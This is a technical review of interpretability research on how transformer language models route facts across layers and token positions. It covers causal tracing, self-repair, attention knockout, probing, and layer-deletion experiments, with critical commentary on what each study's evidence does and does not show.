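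Researchers can follow the earlier steps by repeating the split further down. The input to a component is also a sum of what earlier components added, so they can divide it in the same way as the final score. Ferrando and Voita (2024) do this in their work on information-flow routes. They start from the prediction and move downward, keeping only the connections that contribute most at each step and then tracing where those came from. Gu and colleagues describe the result as a sparse graph of the computation behind a prediction.

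In the Eiffel Tower example, such a graph could lead from the answer back to layer 25 and then to layer 10, and cross from the last position to the words "Eiffel Tower". But a component doesn't necessarily use every large contribution to its input, so researchers still need to test the route by intervening on the model.

### Self-repair

Removing a component seems like the obvious way to check an attribution. But later layers may respond to the removal. Suppose that layer 10 adds 3 to the answer's score, and that layer 20 responds to this by subtracting 2:

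| | Layer 10 adds | Layer 20 adds | Answer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Layer 10 removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 10 removed, layer 20 kept as it was | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The direct contribution of layer 10 is 3, the difference between the first and last rows. But when layer 10 is removed, layer 20 has nothing to subtract, so the score falls by only 1. The 2-point difference between the direct contribution and this fall is called self-repair. Another form of self-repair is backup, in which a later component that normally adds little replaces the contribution of the removed one.

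McGrath and colleagues found both forms. They replaced the output of one layer's attention or feed-forward part with its output on a different prompt and measured how the direct contributions of all later layers changed. In one example, replacing the attention output at layer 18 made the attention part at layer 20 contribute more. Late feed-forward parts often lowered the score of the model's leading token, but lowered it less when the output of an attention part that promoted the token was replaced.

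Across the prompts, the effect of removal was often smaller than the direct contribution. We would expect it to be larger if removal also deprived later layers of information they need. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, a straight-line fit between direct contribution and compensation explained 92% of the variance, and nearly all of the compensation came from feed-forward parts that subtracted less.

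This model was trained without dropout, which had been one earlier explanation. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the tests to single attention heads, ordinary text and several models, including versions of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. It defined self-repair as the change in the answer's score when a head is removed, minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

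Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Removing a head sometimes even raised the score. For some heads with substantial direct contributions, the contribution had no clear relation to the effect of removal.

Part of the repair comes from $\sigma$, which direct attribution holds fixed, and not from any later component. Suppose the answer's score is 10, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes the hidden state slightly shorter, so the model's rescaling enlarges everything that remains by 2%. The new score is 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect accounts for roughly 30%, but they describe that figure both as a share of self-repair and as a share of the head's direct contribution, and they warn that it is imprecise.

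Another part of the compensation comes from individual neurons that stop subtracting from the answer's score. After one head in layer 30 of Llama-7B was removed, a single neuron in the final feed-forward layer made up for at least 10% of the head's contribution in over 40% of the cases where the head had mattered most. In Pythia-160M, the neurons that did this varied with the text.

So removing an important component can make it look unimportant. Rushing and Nanda think researchers can still find the most important components this way, because a few matter far more than the rest and self-repair is usually incomplete. They also caution that removal puts a model into states no text would produce, and that some self-repair may be only a side effect of this.

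They offer a more speculative explanation for the rest. Several heads at different layers may be able to do the same job, such as copying a name. The earliest one does it and adds a signal that the job is done, and the later ones then stay inactive. In support, they gave backup heads the residual stream that the usual name-copying heads receive, and the backup heads began to copy names. If this explanation is right, upper layers depend on lower ones in a way the ladder picture leaves out, since they do less when a lower layer has already done the work. But it can't hold for every head, because some, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to have backups.

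## How a fact travels from the subject to the answer

When a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", it makes this prediction at the position of "downtown". Attention has to bring information about the Space Needle there from earlier positions, so the fact moves across the text as well as up the layers. Researchers have followed this movement by restoring hidden states, blocking attention and deleting what arrives at the last position. They found a typical route, but it differs between models, and the layer where an intervention works best isn't necessarily the layer that stores the fact.

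### Restoring one hidden state at a time

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that runs the model three times on the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the normal prompt, and the researchers save every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", so that "Seattle" becomes less likely.
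3. In the restoration run, they add the noise again but put back one saved hidden state, at one layer and one position. The model then computes everything above it as usual.

The measure is the probability of the right answer that the restored state recovers, called its indirect effect:

$$\text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

If "Seattle" has a probability of 60% in the clean run, 5% in the corrupted run and 35% after the restoration, the noise lowered the probability by 55 percentage points, and restoring this one state recovered 30 of them.

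Meng and colleagues averaged the effect over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 points on average. Restoring states in the upper layers at the last position recovered much of this, as expected, since the answer comes out there. But restoring the state at the subject's last token also had a strong effect in the middle layers, peaking at 8.7 points at layer 15. At that token, restoring the contributions of feed-forward parts recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring those of attention only 1.6. At the last position, attention mattered more.

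A restored state contains everything the lower layers have written at its position, so the peak doesn't mean that layer 15 retrieved the fact. The peak may have more to do with timing. In the lowest layers, the vector over "Needle" contains little information about "Space", and by the highest layers, the last position may already have received information from the corrupted version.

Another experiment by Meng and colleagues gives better evidence of a lookup. They restored states as before, but held the feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring states in higher layers kept most of its effect. This difference did not appear when they held attention at its corrupted values instead. A restored state in a low layer therefore helps mainly because the feed-forward parts of the middle layers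 transform it, which supports the dependence claim.

From this, Meng and colleagues proposed a clear version of the transport claim. In their account, feed-forward modules in the middle layers retrieve properties of the subject at its last token, their outputs add up in the residual stream, and attention in the high layers copies the sum to the last position in the prompt.

### Blocking the path to the last position

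Causal tracing identifies states that can restore an answer, but not the layers at which information leaves them. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) looked for these layers in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, using attention knockout. They stopped the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions by adding minus infinity to the relevant attention scores before the softmax, which sets those attention weights to zero. They did this across a window of neighbouring layers, 9 of the 48 in GPT-2 XL and 5 of the 28 in GPT-J, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. The test used about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model normally completed correctly.

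Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this damage came at lower layers. The relation reached the last position first even when the prompt mentioned it after the subject. For the Space Needle, the route would look like this:

1. In the early layers, feed-forward parts add related information, such as "Seattle", to the vector over "Needle". Geva and colleagues call this enrichment.
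2. The last position takes in the relation, which calls for a city.
3. In the upper layers, attention at the last position extracts the matching attribute from the vector over "Needle".

To examine enrichment, the researchers applied the unembedding to the vector at the subject's last token and took the 50 highest-ranked tokens. After removing common words and word fragments, they measured what share appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the share at other positions. Averaging the subject's token embeddings gave only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, so most of these associations were not readable before the first layer. The researchers then set the outputs of ten consecutive attention or feed-forward parts to zero and found that the associations came mainly from the early feed-forward parts.

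The measure counts any related word, even if it is not a correct attribute of the subject. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, they included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The method is a logit lens, so it could also miss associations that the lower layers encode along other directions.

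Attention extracted the attribute in about 70% of the predictions. Geva and colleagues also found that the heads involved often encode the link between subject and attribute in their weights. An attention head multiplies each vector by a matrix before moving it, and that matrix can turn the vector for "Space Needle" into one for "Seattle". When this happens, the head performs part of the lookup, so the last position can receive an answer that wasn't complete at the subject.

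Knockout blocks only the direct path. Information about the subject could still move to the word "in" at a low layer and from there to "downtown", and the test would not detect it. Blocking some positions also shifts attention to the others, which can itself impair the model's output. Even so, the knockout results are strong evidence that these two models need to move information between positions within particular ranges of layers.

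### Why a successful edit doesn't locate a fact

Meng and colleagues also tested their account by changing the weights of a single feed-forward part, with a method called ROME. They treated its second matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key $k_*$ is the part's internal activation at the end of "Space Needle", averaged over different preceding texts. For the value $v_*$, they searched for an output that makes the model answer "Paris". They then changed the matrix so that the key returns the new value:

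$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$, which they estimated from Wikipedia text, limits the effect on other keys.

On a standard editing test, GPT-2 XL gave the target answer 22.2% of the time before editing and 99.8% after editing with ROME. But ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so success on the edited question is weak evidence about where the model stores facts. ROME's edits also generalised to other wordings without changing unrelated facts, which Meng and colleagues took as confirmation that the middle feed-forward parts store facts.

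In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues disputed the inference. They found that the layers where causal tracing has the largest effect don't predict where editing works best. Their criticism applies to the many studies that check a claim about location by editing there. A successful edit doesn't show that the component had to be edited, that it was the best place to edit, or that editing works better where the tracing effect is stronger.

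The residual stream helps explain the mismatch. An edit works if it writes a strong enough new answer into the stream before the last position reads the subject, even if it doesn't change the place where the old fact was stored.

One reply is that, as Meng and colleagues originally conjectured, the feed-forward part of any middle layer could store any fact equally well, in which case tracing needn't identify the best layer to edit. This defends the general mechanism but gives up the claim that tracing can locate an individual fact. Another reasonable reply is that tracing concerns the states a model uses during a run, while editing concerns how easily its weights can be changed, but then ROME's success can't validate the tracing results. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) took the more informative approach of measuring ROME's success at each layer, in Mamba and in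 the transformer Pythia.

The role of the feed-forward parts also varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) repeated the tracing in several model families and added a test that blocks each part's output directly. In models based on Qwen, the early attention parts contributed more than the feed-forward parts at the subject's last token. In these models, the route may therefore still start at the subject but depend mostly on attention there.

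Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg went further in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026). They used patching to search for sets of layers that are enough to compute an attribute. They found that these sets often skip layers and contain several necessary steps, and that the same model could compute the same fact through different sets. They call the idea that specific feed-forward layers store facts "simplistic and misleading", but note that a path that works under intervention may not be one the model uses in a normal run.

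### Facts that the prompt supplies

A model can also take a fact from its prompt. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied this in *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?*, using LLaMA 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. For each of 50 well-known facts, they had ChatGPT write 100 texts supporting the fact and 100 supporting a false alternative, such as the claim that the film director Mike Flanagan is a graphic designer. They then gave LLaMA 2 one of these texts, followed by a question such as "What is Mike Flanagan's occupation?"

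Ju and colleagues always used the same question, so any difference between hidden states at its tokens came from the preceding text. They trained a linear probe on each layer to tell whether that text was true or false, and scored it by usable information. Tokens that name the subject or the relation, such as "Mike" and "occupation", held more of this information than the other tokens in the lower layers, but less in the higher ones. At the last token of the question, the information mostly increased with depth, although in the 70B model it fell in the last few layers.

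This looks like movement from the subject toward the place where the answer will appear. Ju and colleagues attribute it to attention, but they didn't test this by blocking attention. The probe could also have picked up the topic of the text, since an article about design differs from one about film in many ways besides the stated occupation.

They also tested a fact that LLaMA couldn't have learned in training, one of four random passwords for "the president's laptop". The 70B model answered almost perfectly, even when up to five unrelated texts stood between the password and the question. The probe results at the last token changed much more (the maximum is 2 bits):

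| Layers of the 70B model | No unrelated texts | Five unrelated texts |
|---|---|---|
| 25–29 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| 35–39 | 1.08 | −0.44 |
| 45–49 | 1.83 | 1.65 |
| 75–79 | 0.95 | 0.43 |

Ju and colleagues describe this as gradual forgetting in the middle layers, but the password can't have been lost if the model goes on to answer correctly. Usable information can't be negative by definition, because a predictor can always ignore the hidden state. The negative values therefore mean that the trained probe did worse on new texts than guessing would. A simpler interpretation is that the password was still at other positions at layer 39, and attention brought it to the last token by layer 49. It could also have been at the last token already, in a form a linear probe can't read.

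### Attributes before answers

Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, examined what can be read from the last token position before the answer appears there. They gave Llama models prompts about 50 chemical elements, such as "The atomic number of Mg is", in 11 wordings, and trained linear probes to predict numerical attributes from the hidden state at that position. The probes already did well in the middle layers. With the logit lens, however, the answer "12" entered the top 50 tokens only in the late layers of Llama 3 8B, after words like "and".

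Lei and Cooper conclude that the middle layers encode the fact but don't yet express it in language. However, the two tools also differ in that the probe learns where the atomic number is encoded, while the logit lens can only read directions that the unembedding uses. A probe can also memorize which number goes with which element, as in Hewitt and Liang's control task, unless the test elements are left out of its training data.

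The middle layers also contained attributes other than the one requested. There, a probe could predict an element's group (its column in the periodic table) equally well whether the prompt was about the group or the atomic number. In the later layers, it did much worse unless the prompt was about the group. This fits enrichment followed by extraction, except that here the unrequested attributes had also reached the last position.

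An intervention by Lei and Cooper provided some causal evidence. They placed the elements on a spiral, with the group as the angle and the atomic number as the height, and fitted a linear map between the spiral and the hidden states. They used the map to construct a hidden state for an element without using that element's own state, then inserted the constructed state at the last position in layer 20 of the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. The model's answer was within 2 of the right atomic number for 70% of the elements. Shuffling the angles reduced this to 20%. But a similar spiral reached 48% when the prompt was about ordinary numbers and didn't mention elements, so part of the effect may come from how the model represents numbers in general.

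Above layer 30, the intervention stopped working and the model often produced no number. Lei and Cooper suggest that the other positions had determined the output by that layer.

### From the request to the content

A hidden state can affect the answer either because it contains the fact or because it specifies which fact later layers should look up. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, tried to separate these roles, which they call content and routing. They gave three small chat models questions that name two countries, such as Kenya and China, and ask for the continent of the first or the second.

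To find the content, they recorded the hidden state at the last position for six questions, two each with the answers Africa, Asia and Europe. They averaged the states for each continent and subtracted the average of all six. The three differences add up to zero, so they span a plane. If $P$ projects a vector onto this plane and $\mu$ is the overall average, the deletion is

$$h' = h - P\,(h-\mu).$$

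Each deletion moved the state to the average point of the plane, which favours no continent, and left everything outside the plane unchanged. After a deletion at one layer, the researchers ran the remaining layers and measured how much of the correct continent's lead over the other country's continent was lost. They counted only the loss beyond that caused by the most harmful of eight random changes of the same size.

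| Model | Number of layers | Layers where deletion damages the answer | Layer of the transfer test | Code tables that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 36 | 27–36 | 34 | 1 of 5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 14–28 | 28 | 0 of 4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 18–34 | 33 | 0 of 2 |

The damage near the top is unsurprising, because the plane there probably includes the directions that score "Africa" and "Asia". The layer where the damage starts is more informative, but the fact may arrive earlier. The deletion affects only the last position, so attention in later layers can copy the content again from the country's name. In a separate test on Qwen with one country per question, the state at layer 21 was closer to the right continent than to the alternative in 69.8% of cases, although deletion did no measurable damage until layer 27. The start of the damage may therefore mark the point where the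 model can no longer replace the deleted content.

In the transfer test, Wei and colleagues checked whether the content is more than a preference for a particular word. They took the difference between the "Africa" and "Asia" averages from questions with nouns as answers and added it while the model was answering with an adjective. This shifted the answer from "African" toward "Asian" in all three models. They then had the models answer in invented codes, with a table in the prompt such as Africa = dax and Asia = wug. They used only the eleven tables with which a model had answered every test question correctly, and the same change reliably shifted the answer with just one of them.

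Wei and colleagues conclude that nouns and adjectives share this component, but that it depends on the form of the answer. They didn't test why the codes failed, but the choice of layer may explain it. Layer 28 is the top layer of Llama, so only rescaling and the unembedding follow it. A change that favours "Asia" there can also favour "Asian" if the two words have similar unembedding vectors, but the model has no layer left to translate the continent into "wug". Qwen has two layers left after the change and Gemma has one. The failure therefore doesn't rule out a more general representation of the continent in a lower layer. Making the same change at layer 14 of Llama would be a better test.

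To study routing, Wei and colleagues asked Qwen questions that each concerned a single country. They took the difference between the hidden states for two countries, then removed from it the continent plane and a direction for choosing between listed items. The remaining direction distinguished the two countries in new wordings at every layer, but deleting it damaged the answer only from layer 28. At layer 32, deleting it reduced the model's preference for the right continent but changed none of the 96 answers. Moving the state along this direction to the other country's side changed 15 answers and also shifted the continent content at layer 36, while replacing the whole state changed all 96 answers.

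So later layers can use this direction to determine the content, but the evidence doesn't show that they need it. The last position may also hold more facts than the answer requires. In the base version of Qwen 2.5 3B, the researchers intervened at layer 26 to change which of two countries the model selected. They could then steer most runs to either country's capital at layers 27 to 29. None of the three chat models passed the full version of this test.

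### When information doesn't reach the answer

Information can be readable at the last position without appearing in what the model writes. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on four models to predict whether a user's request needs outside information, whether it needs processing, and whether it changes something in the world, as a booking does. The probes got all three labels right for 92.5% to 94.8% of 920 requests. When asked to name the labels, with an explanation and four examples, the models scored 54.4% to 69.5%.

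This gap isn't clear evidence of failed transport. The probes learned the labels from 1,600 examples, and the labels follow special rules, such as judging a request only by its literal verbs. Classifiers that used only the text of the request also reached 83% to 86%. They did much worse than the probes on requests with misleading wording, so the hidden states seem to contain something beyond surface cues. But Choo and colleagues didn't test whether the models use this information when they choose a tool.

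In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models how often a letter occurs in a word. The answers 1, 2 and 3 were equally common, and the models were right only about a third of the time, close to chance. Yet linear probes could read the count from the word's last token with over 80% accuracy at most layers, even for words the probes had not been trained on.

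Datta and colleagues conclude that the models often compute the right answer and then suppress it in the last two layers. They used the logit lens to track how much more probable the model's eventual wrong answer was than the right one. In Qwen 2.5 3B, which nearly always answers "1", the last attention sublayer widened this gap by about 9 points and the last feed-forward sublayer by 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, the last feed-forward sublayer widened it by about 7.5 points.

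"Suppress" is a strong word for this, because the gap also grows by 20 points if the wrong answer rises from 30% to 50% while the right one stays at 20%. It's also doubtful that the models had computed the answer. Datta and colleagues trained a separate probe for each letter, so a probe for "p" only has to read how many times "p" occurs in "apple". To answer, the model also has to use the question to select the right letter and then carry the result to the last position.

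Much of the loss seems to occur on this path. In Qwen 2.5 3B, probe accuracy was above 90% within single tokens in the lowest layers and above 80% at the end of the word, but consistently lower at the end of the prompt. Activation patching showed that, from the middle layers on, information moved from the word and the letter toward later positions, but Datta and colleagues found no attention head that specialised in moving it. The last layers may make the error worse, but by then the count is already harder to read at the position that produces the answer.

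For factual answers, movement across positions matters as much as movement up the layers. A fact represented at the word "Needle" can affect the word predicted after "downtown" only if attention moves it to "downtown", and an attention head may change it on the way.

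## Removing, swapping and re-running layers

If each layer builds on the result of the layer below, deleting or reordering layers should ruin the computation above them. Researchers can test this because a transformer still runs with a layer missing or out of place. Most of the models tested still work without almost any single middle layer, which rules out the strict claim that every layer needs the one directly beneath it. But the residual stream can hide dependence between layers that are further apart, and experiments that measure one layer's effect on another do find some.

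### Deleting a layer or swapping two neighbours

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted and swapped layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, without retraining them, and ran the models on a million tokens of text. Deleting a layer means the residual stream carries its input unchanged to the next layer. Swapping means running two neighbouring layers in the opposite order.

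When Lad and colleagues deleted or swapped layers, the models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy, and those with more layers tolerated the changes better. That range can't include the first layer, because deleting or swapping it made the models spread their probability over very many tokens. The researchers therefore see the first layer as an extension of the embedding. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia, while GPT-2 largely kept its predictions. In the middle of the stack, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one.

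From these results and some further measurements, which also covered Microsoft's Phi models, they proposed four stages of inference:

1. In detokenization, the early layers combine the tokens of a word or name. Attention in these layers concentrates on the five preceding positions.
2. In feature engineering, the layers build up information about the context. Probes read this information better and better, but the logit lens shows little progress toward the next token.
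3. In prediction ensembling, which starts at about the midpoint, many neurons each raise the scores of particular tokens, and the logit lens moves toward the final output.
4. In residual sharpening, neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens outnumber those that raise them.

Lad and colleagues call this division into stages a hypothesis, and say that the boundaries are fuzzy and the patterns hold only on average. The deletion and swapping experiments mainly show that layers at the two ends of the stack behave differently from the rest. The evidence for the boundary between the second and third stages comes from the logit lens and neuron counts, so the lens's problems apply here too.

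### Rearranging the whole middle of a model

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, changed many layers at once, mainly in Llama 2 7B and BERT-large. They ran the lowest and highest layers as usual and altered a block of layers between them. Averaged over several benchmarks, the changes ranked as follows:

| Change to the middle layers | Damage (1 = least) |
|---|---|
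| Run all of them on the same input, average the results, and do this three times | 1 |
| Run them in random order | 2 |
| Run them in reverse order | 3 |
| Run all of them on the same input once and average | 4 |
| Skip them | 5 |
| Replace each with a copy of the centre layer | 6 |

Running layers in the wrong order worked better than removing them, so they still contributed something useful when their input came from the wrong layer. But the layers aren't interchangeable, since replacing them with copies of the centre layer was by far the worst change. Sun and colleagues found that repeating one layer pushes the hidden states away from those the other layers normally receive.

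The first and fourth rows are the most informative about whether the layers depend on one another. When all the middle layers run once on the same input, none receives anything from the others. In the second round, each receives their averaged output, and the model improves. Sun and colleagues had predicted this because they assumed that some layers contribute only after others have prepared the input. They compare the layers to painters sharing a canvas, one of whom paints wheels only if there is already a car.

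The damage also depended on the task. Scores fell fastest on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and on ARC's science questions, but more slowly on tests of common sense. In one GSM8K problem, Llama 2 with parallel layers set up the right calculations but gave 16.50 × 3 as 50.50 instead of 49.50. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that step-by-step reasoning needs the layers in order.

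Answer length may explain part of the difference. If a change leaves each token correct 98% of the time, a 50-token solution is entirely correct only 36% of the time, while a multiple-choice test requires a single choice. Length can't explain the result for ARC, which is also multiple choice. Among other models, Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama 2, but Pythia 6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in layer order.

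### How dependence can survive a deletion

Consider two neighbouring layers that add $f$ and $g$ to a hidden state $h$. The possible results are

$$\text{normal: } h + f(h) + g(h + f(h))$$

$$\text{first layer deleted: } h + g(h)$$

$$\text{layers swapped: } h + g(h) + f(h + g(h))$$

Deleting the first of two layers removes what it adds and also changes what the second layer adds. Swapping keeps both layers, so the result changes only if at least one layer's contribution depends on the other's. Suppose the first layer, $f$, adds 1 to the right answer's score whatever its input, and the second, $g$, adds 1 by itself but 1.2 after $f$. The normal total is 2.2. Deleting $f$ reduces it to 1, while swapping the layers reduces it to 2. If neighbouring layers mostly add their contributions independently, we would expect swaps to do less harm than deletions, as has been found.

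However, swapping neighbouring layers can't test whether a layer depends on a much earlier one. In the earlier example, layer 25 used the feature "a Paris landmark" from layer 10, and it would still receive that feature if we swapped layers 10 and 11. Even if all of a model's connections were this long, it could still work after any swap of neighbours.

Deleting layer 10 would break the connection, but this would only affect texts about landmarks in Paris, so an average over a million tokens would hardly change. Later layers may also compensate for the deletion through self-repair. Lad and colleagues suspect that residual connections lead training to produce many shallow sub-networks that work in parallel, so a model rarely relies on a single path. That would explain why models still work when a layer is deleted, but so would many specialised connections that each matter for only a few texts.

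### Measuring one layer's effect on later layers

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured dependence between layers more directly. They skipped a layer $s$ and recorded how much this changed what each later layer $l$ added to the residual stream. If $\Delta_l$ is what layer $l$ adds in a normal run and $\bar\Delta_l$ is what it adds after the skip, then

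$$\text{effect of } s \text{ on } l = \frac{\lVert \Delta_l - \bar\Delta_l \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_l \rVert}$$

For example, if layer $l$ normally adds (3, 4) but adds (3, 1) after the skip, the difference has length 3 and the normal contribution has length 5, so the effect is 3/5 = 0.6. Csordás and colleagues kept the largest value over all positions and prompts, because some layers might build on others only in rare cases. Most results come from Llama 3.1 70B on ten GSM8K problems, but they also tested other Llama and Qwen models.

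Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly changed what later layers added. Skipping a layer in the second half changed what later layers added much less, but affected the model's output about as much. The upper layers therefore seem to make important contributions that depend little on one another.

The contrast was sharper when Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only up to a certain position and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect on later positions, except for a few layers near the top. Some decline is inevitable because no layer above the last one can attend to its output, but that wouldn't produce a sudden change near the middle. At about the same depth, the layers' contributions also became small relative to the residual stream, and the logit lens's predictions began to approach the final output. They conclude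 that the second half mostly refines the prediction of the next token.

In another test, they subtracted layer $s$'s contribution from the input of a single later layer and left everything else unchanged. They found isolated pairs of layers in which the later one builds on the earlier one. Some of these pairs are far apart, so swapping neighbouring layers would miss them.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

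If a model solves a problem step by step through its layers, a problem with more steps should need more of them. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect $e_l$ on later positions:

$$\text{depth score} = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

The score stayed flat as mathematical problems became more difficult and as factual questions required more steps, with 20 examples tested at each level. Linear maps trained from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to each layer of the deeper Qwen 2.5 14B fit best between layers at the same relative depth, as if the larger model spread the same computation over more layers.

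These results weaken the idea that models chain many intermediate results together within one forward pass. But the depth score doesn't count what upper layers do only for the token at their own position, and a final step might take place there. A harder mathematical problem may also need a longer written solution without needing more computation per token. The architecture doesn't prevent such chaining. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems, later steps of a calculation used higher layers, though a fine-tuned Llama mostly didn't show this.

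*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) revisits the question using a task with a one-token answer and a known number of steps. Each prompt tells a family story, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth", and ends just before the word for Elizabeth's relation to Michael. There were 100 stories for each number of steps from 2 to 10. The models came from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families and had up to 14 billion parameters.

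The logit lens showed words for family relations becoming likely about two thirds of the way up in every model. In Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the right answer began to emerge several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones. In most of the smaller models, it began to emerge at the same layer regardless of story length.

This is limited support for adaptive depth, because an answer that a model favours strongly can rank first at a lower layer than one it favours weakly, even if the same layers compute both. The final layers can also replace the answer that the lens shows lower down. Phi-4-Reasoning had up to 50% accuracy on ten-step stories at intermediate layers but only 10% at the final layer, where its top-ranked output was often a blank line to fill in. Curth and colleagues suspect that the prompt format did not suit the model.

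They also used activation patching to track when information about one relation leaves its word and when it reaches the last position. In longer stories it generally left earlier, so the models used more layers to combine information across the text. The exception was GPT-2 Large, where information left at the same depth but reached the last position later. In a first set of stories, which involved only siblings, information also tended to reach the last position earlier when the story was longer, but this pattern disappeared in stories with a wider range of relations.

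Fine-tuning on the task made the effect clearer. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models either by updating all the weights or by LoRA, which trains small additions to the existing weights, in this case only in the attention parts. When all the weights were updated, the right answer appeared at higher layers for longer stories, especially in the larger models. But these models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories of 11 to 15 steps, which were longer than any in their training. The LoRA models kept their language ability and handled the longer stories, but the logit lens showed little sign of adaptive depth in them. Patching, however, showed that both kinds of fine-tuned model used more layers to combine information when the stories were longer.

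Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) found no systematic link between difficulty and depth. Curth and colleagues suspect that they missed it because they defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many tokens. The same could apply to Csordás and colleagues' depth score. Neither result establishes that pretrained models work through a long chain one layer at a time, and the positive evidence comes mainly from the larger models and from models trained for the task.

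### Small changes that later layers amplify

Deleting every layer in turn to test it is slow, so many studies estimate a layer's importance from how much it changes its input. They use one minus the cosine similarity between the vectors entering and leaving the layer. A layer that barely changes the vector's direction scores near zero, and researchers conclude that the model could work without it.

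*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte et al., 2026) proves that this inference can fail completely. For any dataset without repeated inputs and any score above zero, however small, the paper constructs a transformer that answers every item correctly and whose lowest-scoring layer has exactly that score. Deleting that layer reduces accuracy to zero, because later layers amplify the tiny change it makes.

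Layer 16 of the open model OLMo has a very low importance score, but deleting it cut accuracy by 66% on average across ten datasets. Hinostroza and colleagues compared the scores of the 28 middle layers of OLMo, Mistral and Pythia with the change in accuracy after deleting each layer. The correlation was −0.15 in OLMo, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.46 in Pythia. A score that perfectly predicted the effect of deletion would have a correlation close to −1.

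They also report that the score ranked a layer wrongly in 93.8% of cases. This is a strict measure, because it counts every layer that misses its exact place among 28, and random ranking would miss 96.4% of the time. Their rate of substantial errors, 53.6%, is more informative.

The importance of a layer also varied with the task. Deleting layer 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on a mathematical dataset and by about 1% on a programming one. Deleting layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy on the mathematical dataset by about 25%. When Hinostroza and colleagues deleted several layers in turn, removing one could make another more or less important, so a layer's importance depends on which other layers remain as well as on the task.

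The same caution applies to Csordás and colleagues' finding that upper layers add little relative to the residual stream, since a small addition can still matter. Their layer-skipping experiments don't have this weakness.

### Middle layers and abstract rules

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, argue that the middle layers turn information about particular words into abstract rules. They gave Qwen3-8B sequences that follow the same pattern with different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which both have the form ABBA. They trained a probe on what each layer adds for sequences using one set of words, then tested it on sequences using the other set. The probe identified the pattern best in the middle layers, at about the depth where the words themselves became harder to identify.

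To test whether later layers use the output of the middle layers, they measured one layer's effect on another in the same way as Csordás and colleagues. They skipped a layer throughout, skipped it only while the model read the prompt, or subtracted its contribution from the input of a single later layer, either at all positions or only at those the model was generating. In each case, the middle layers tended to have the largest effects.

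Zhang and colleagues also ranked attention heads by a statistical measure of the information that pairs of heads carry jointly but neither head carries alone. In Qwen3-8B, the high-scoring heads were concentrated in the middle layers. In Gemma 3 12B, accuracy fell most when the highest-scoring heads were removed first, less when heads were removed at random, and least when the lowest-scoring heads were removed first.

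This is good evidence that reasoning tasks depend on the middle layers, but weaker evidence that the layers matter because they form rules. The head scores use the length of each head's output vector over time, but not its direction, and come from ten GSM8K problems. The deletion experiments measured effects on mathematical reasoning, not on the ABBA patterns. The evidence connecting rules to reasoning is therefore that the two appear at similar depths.

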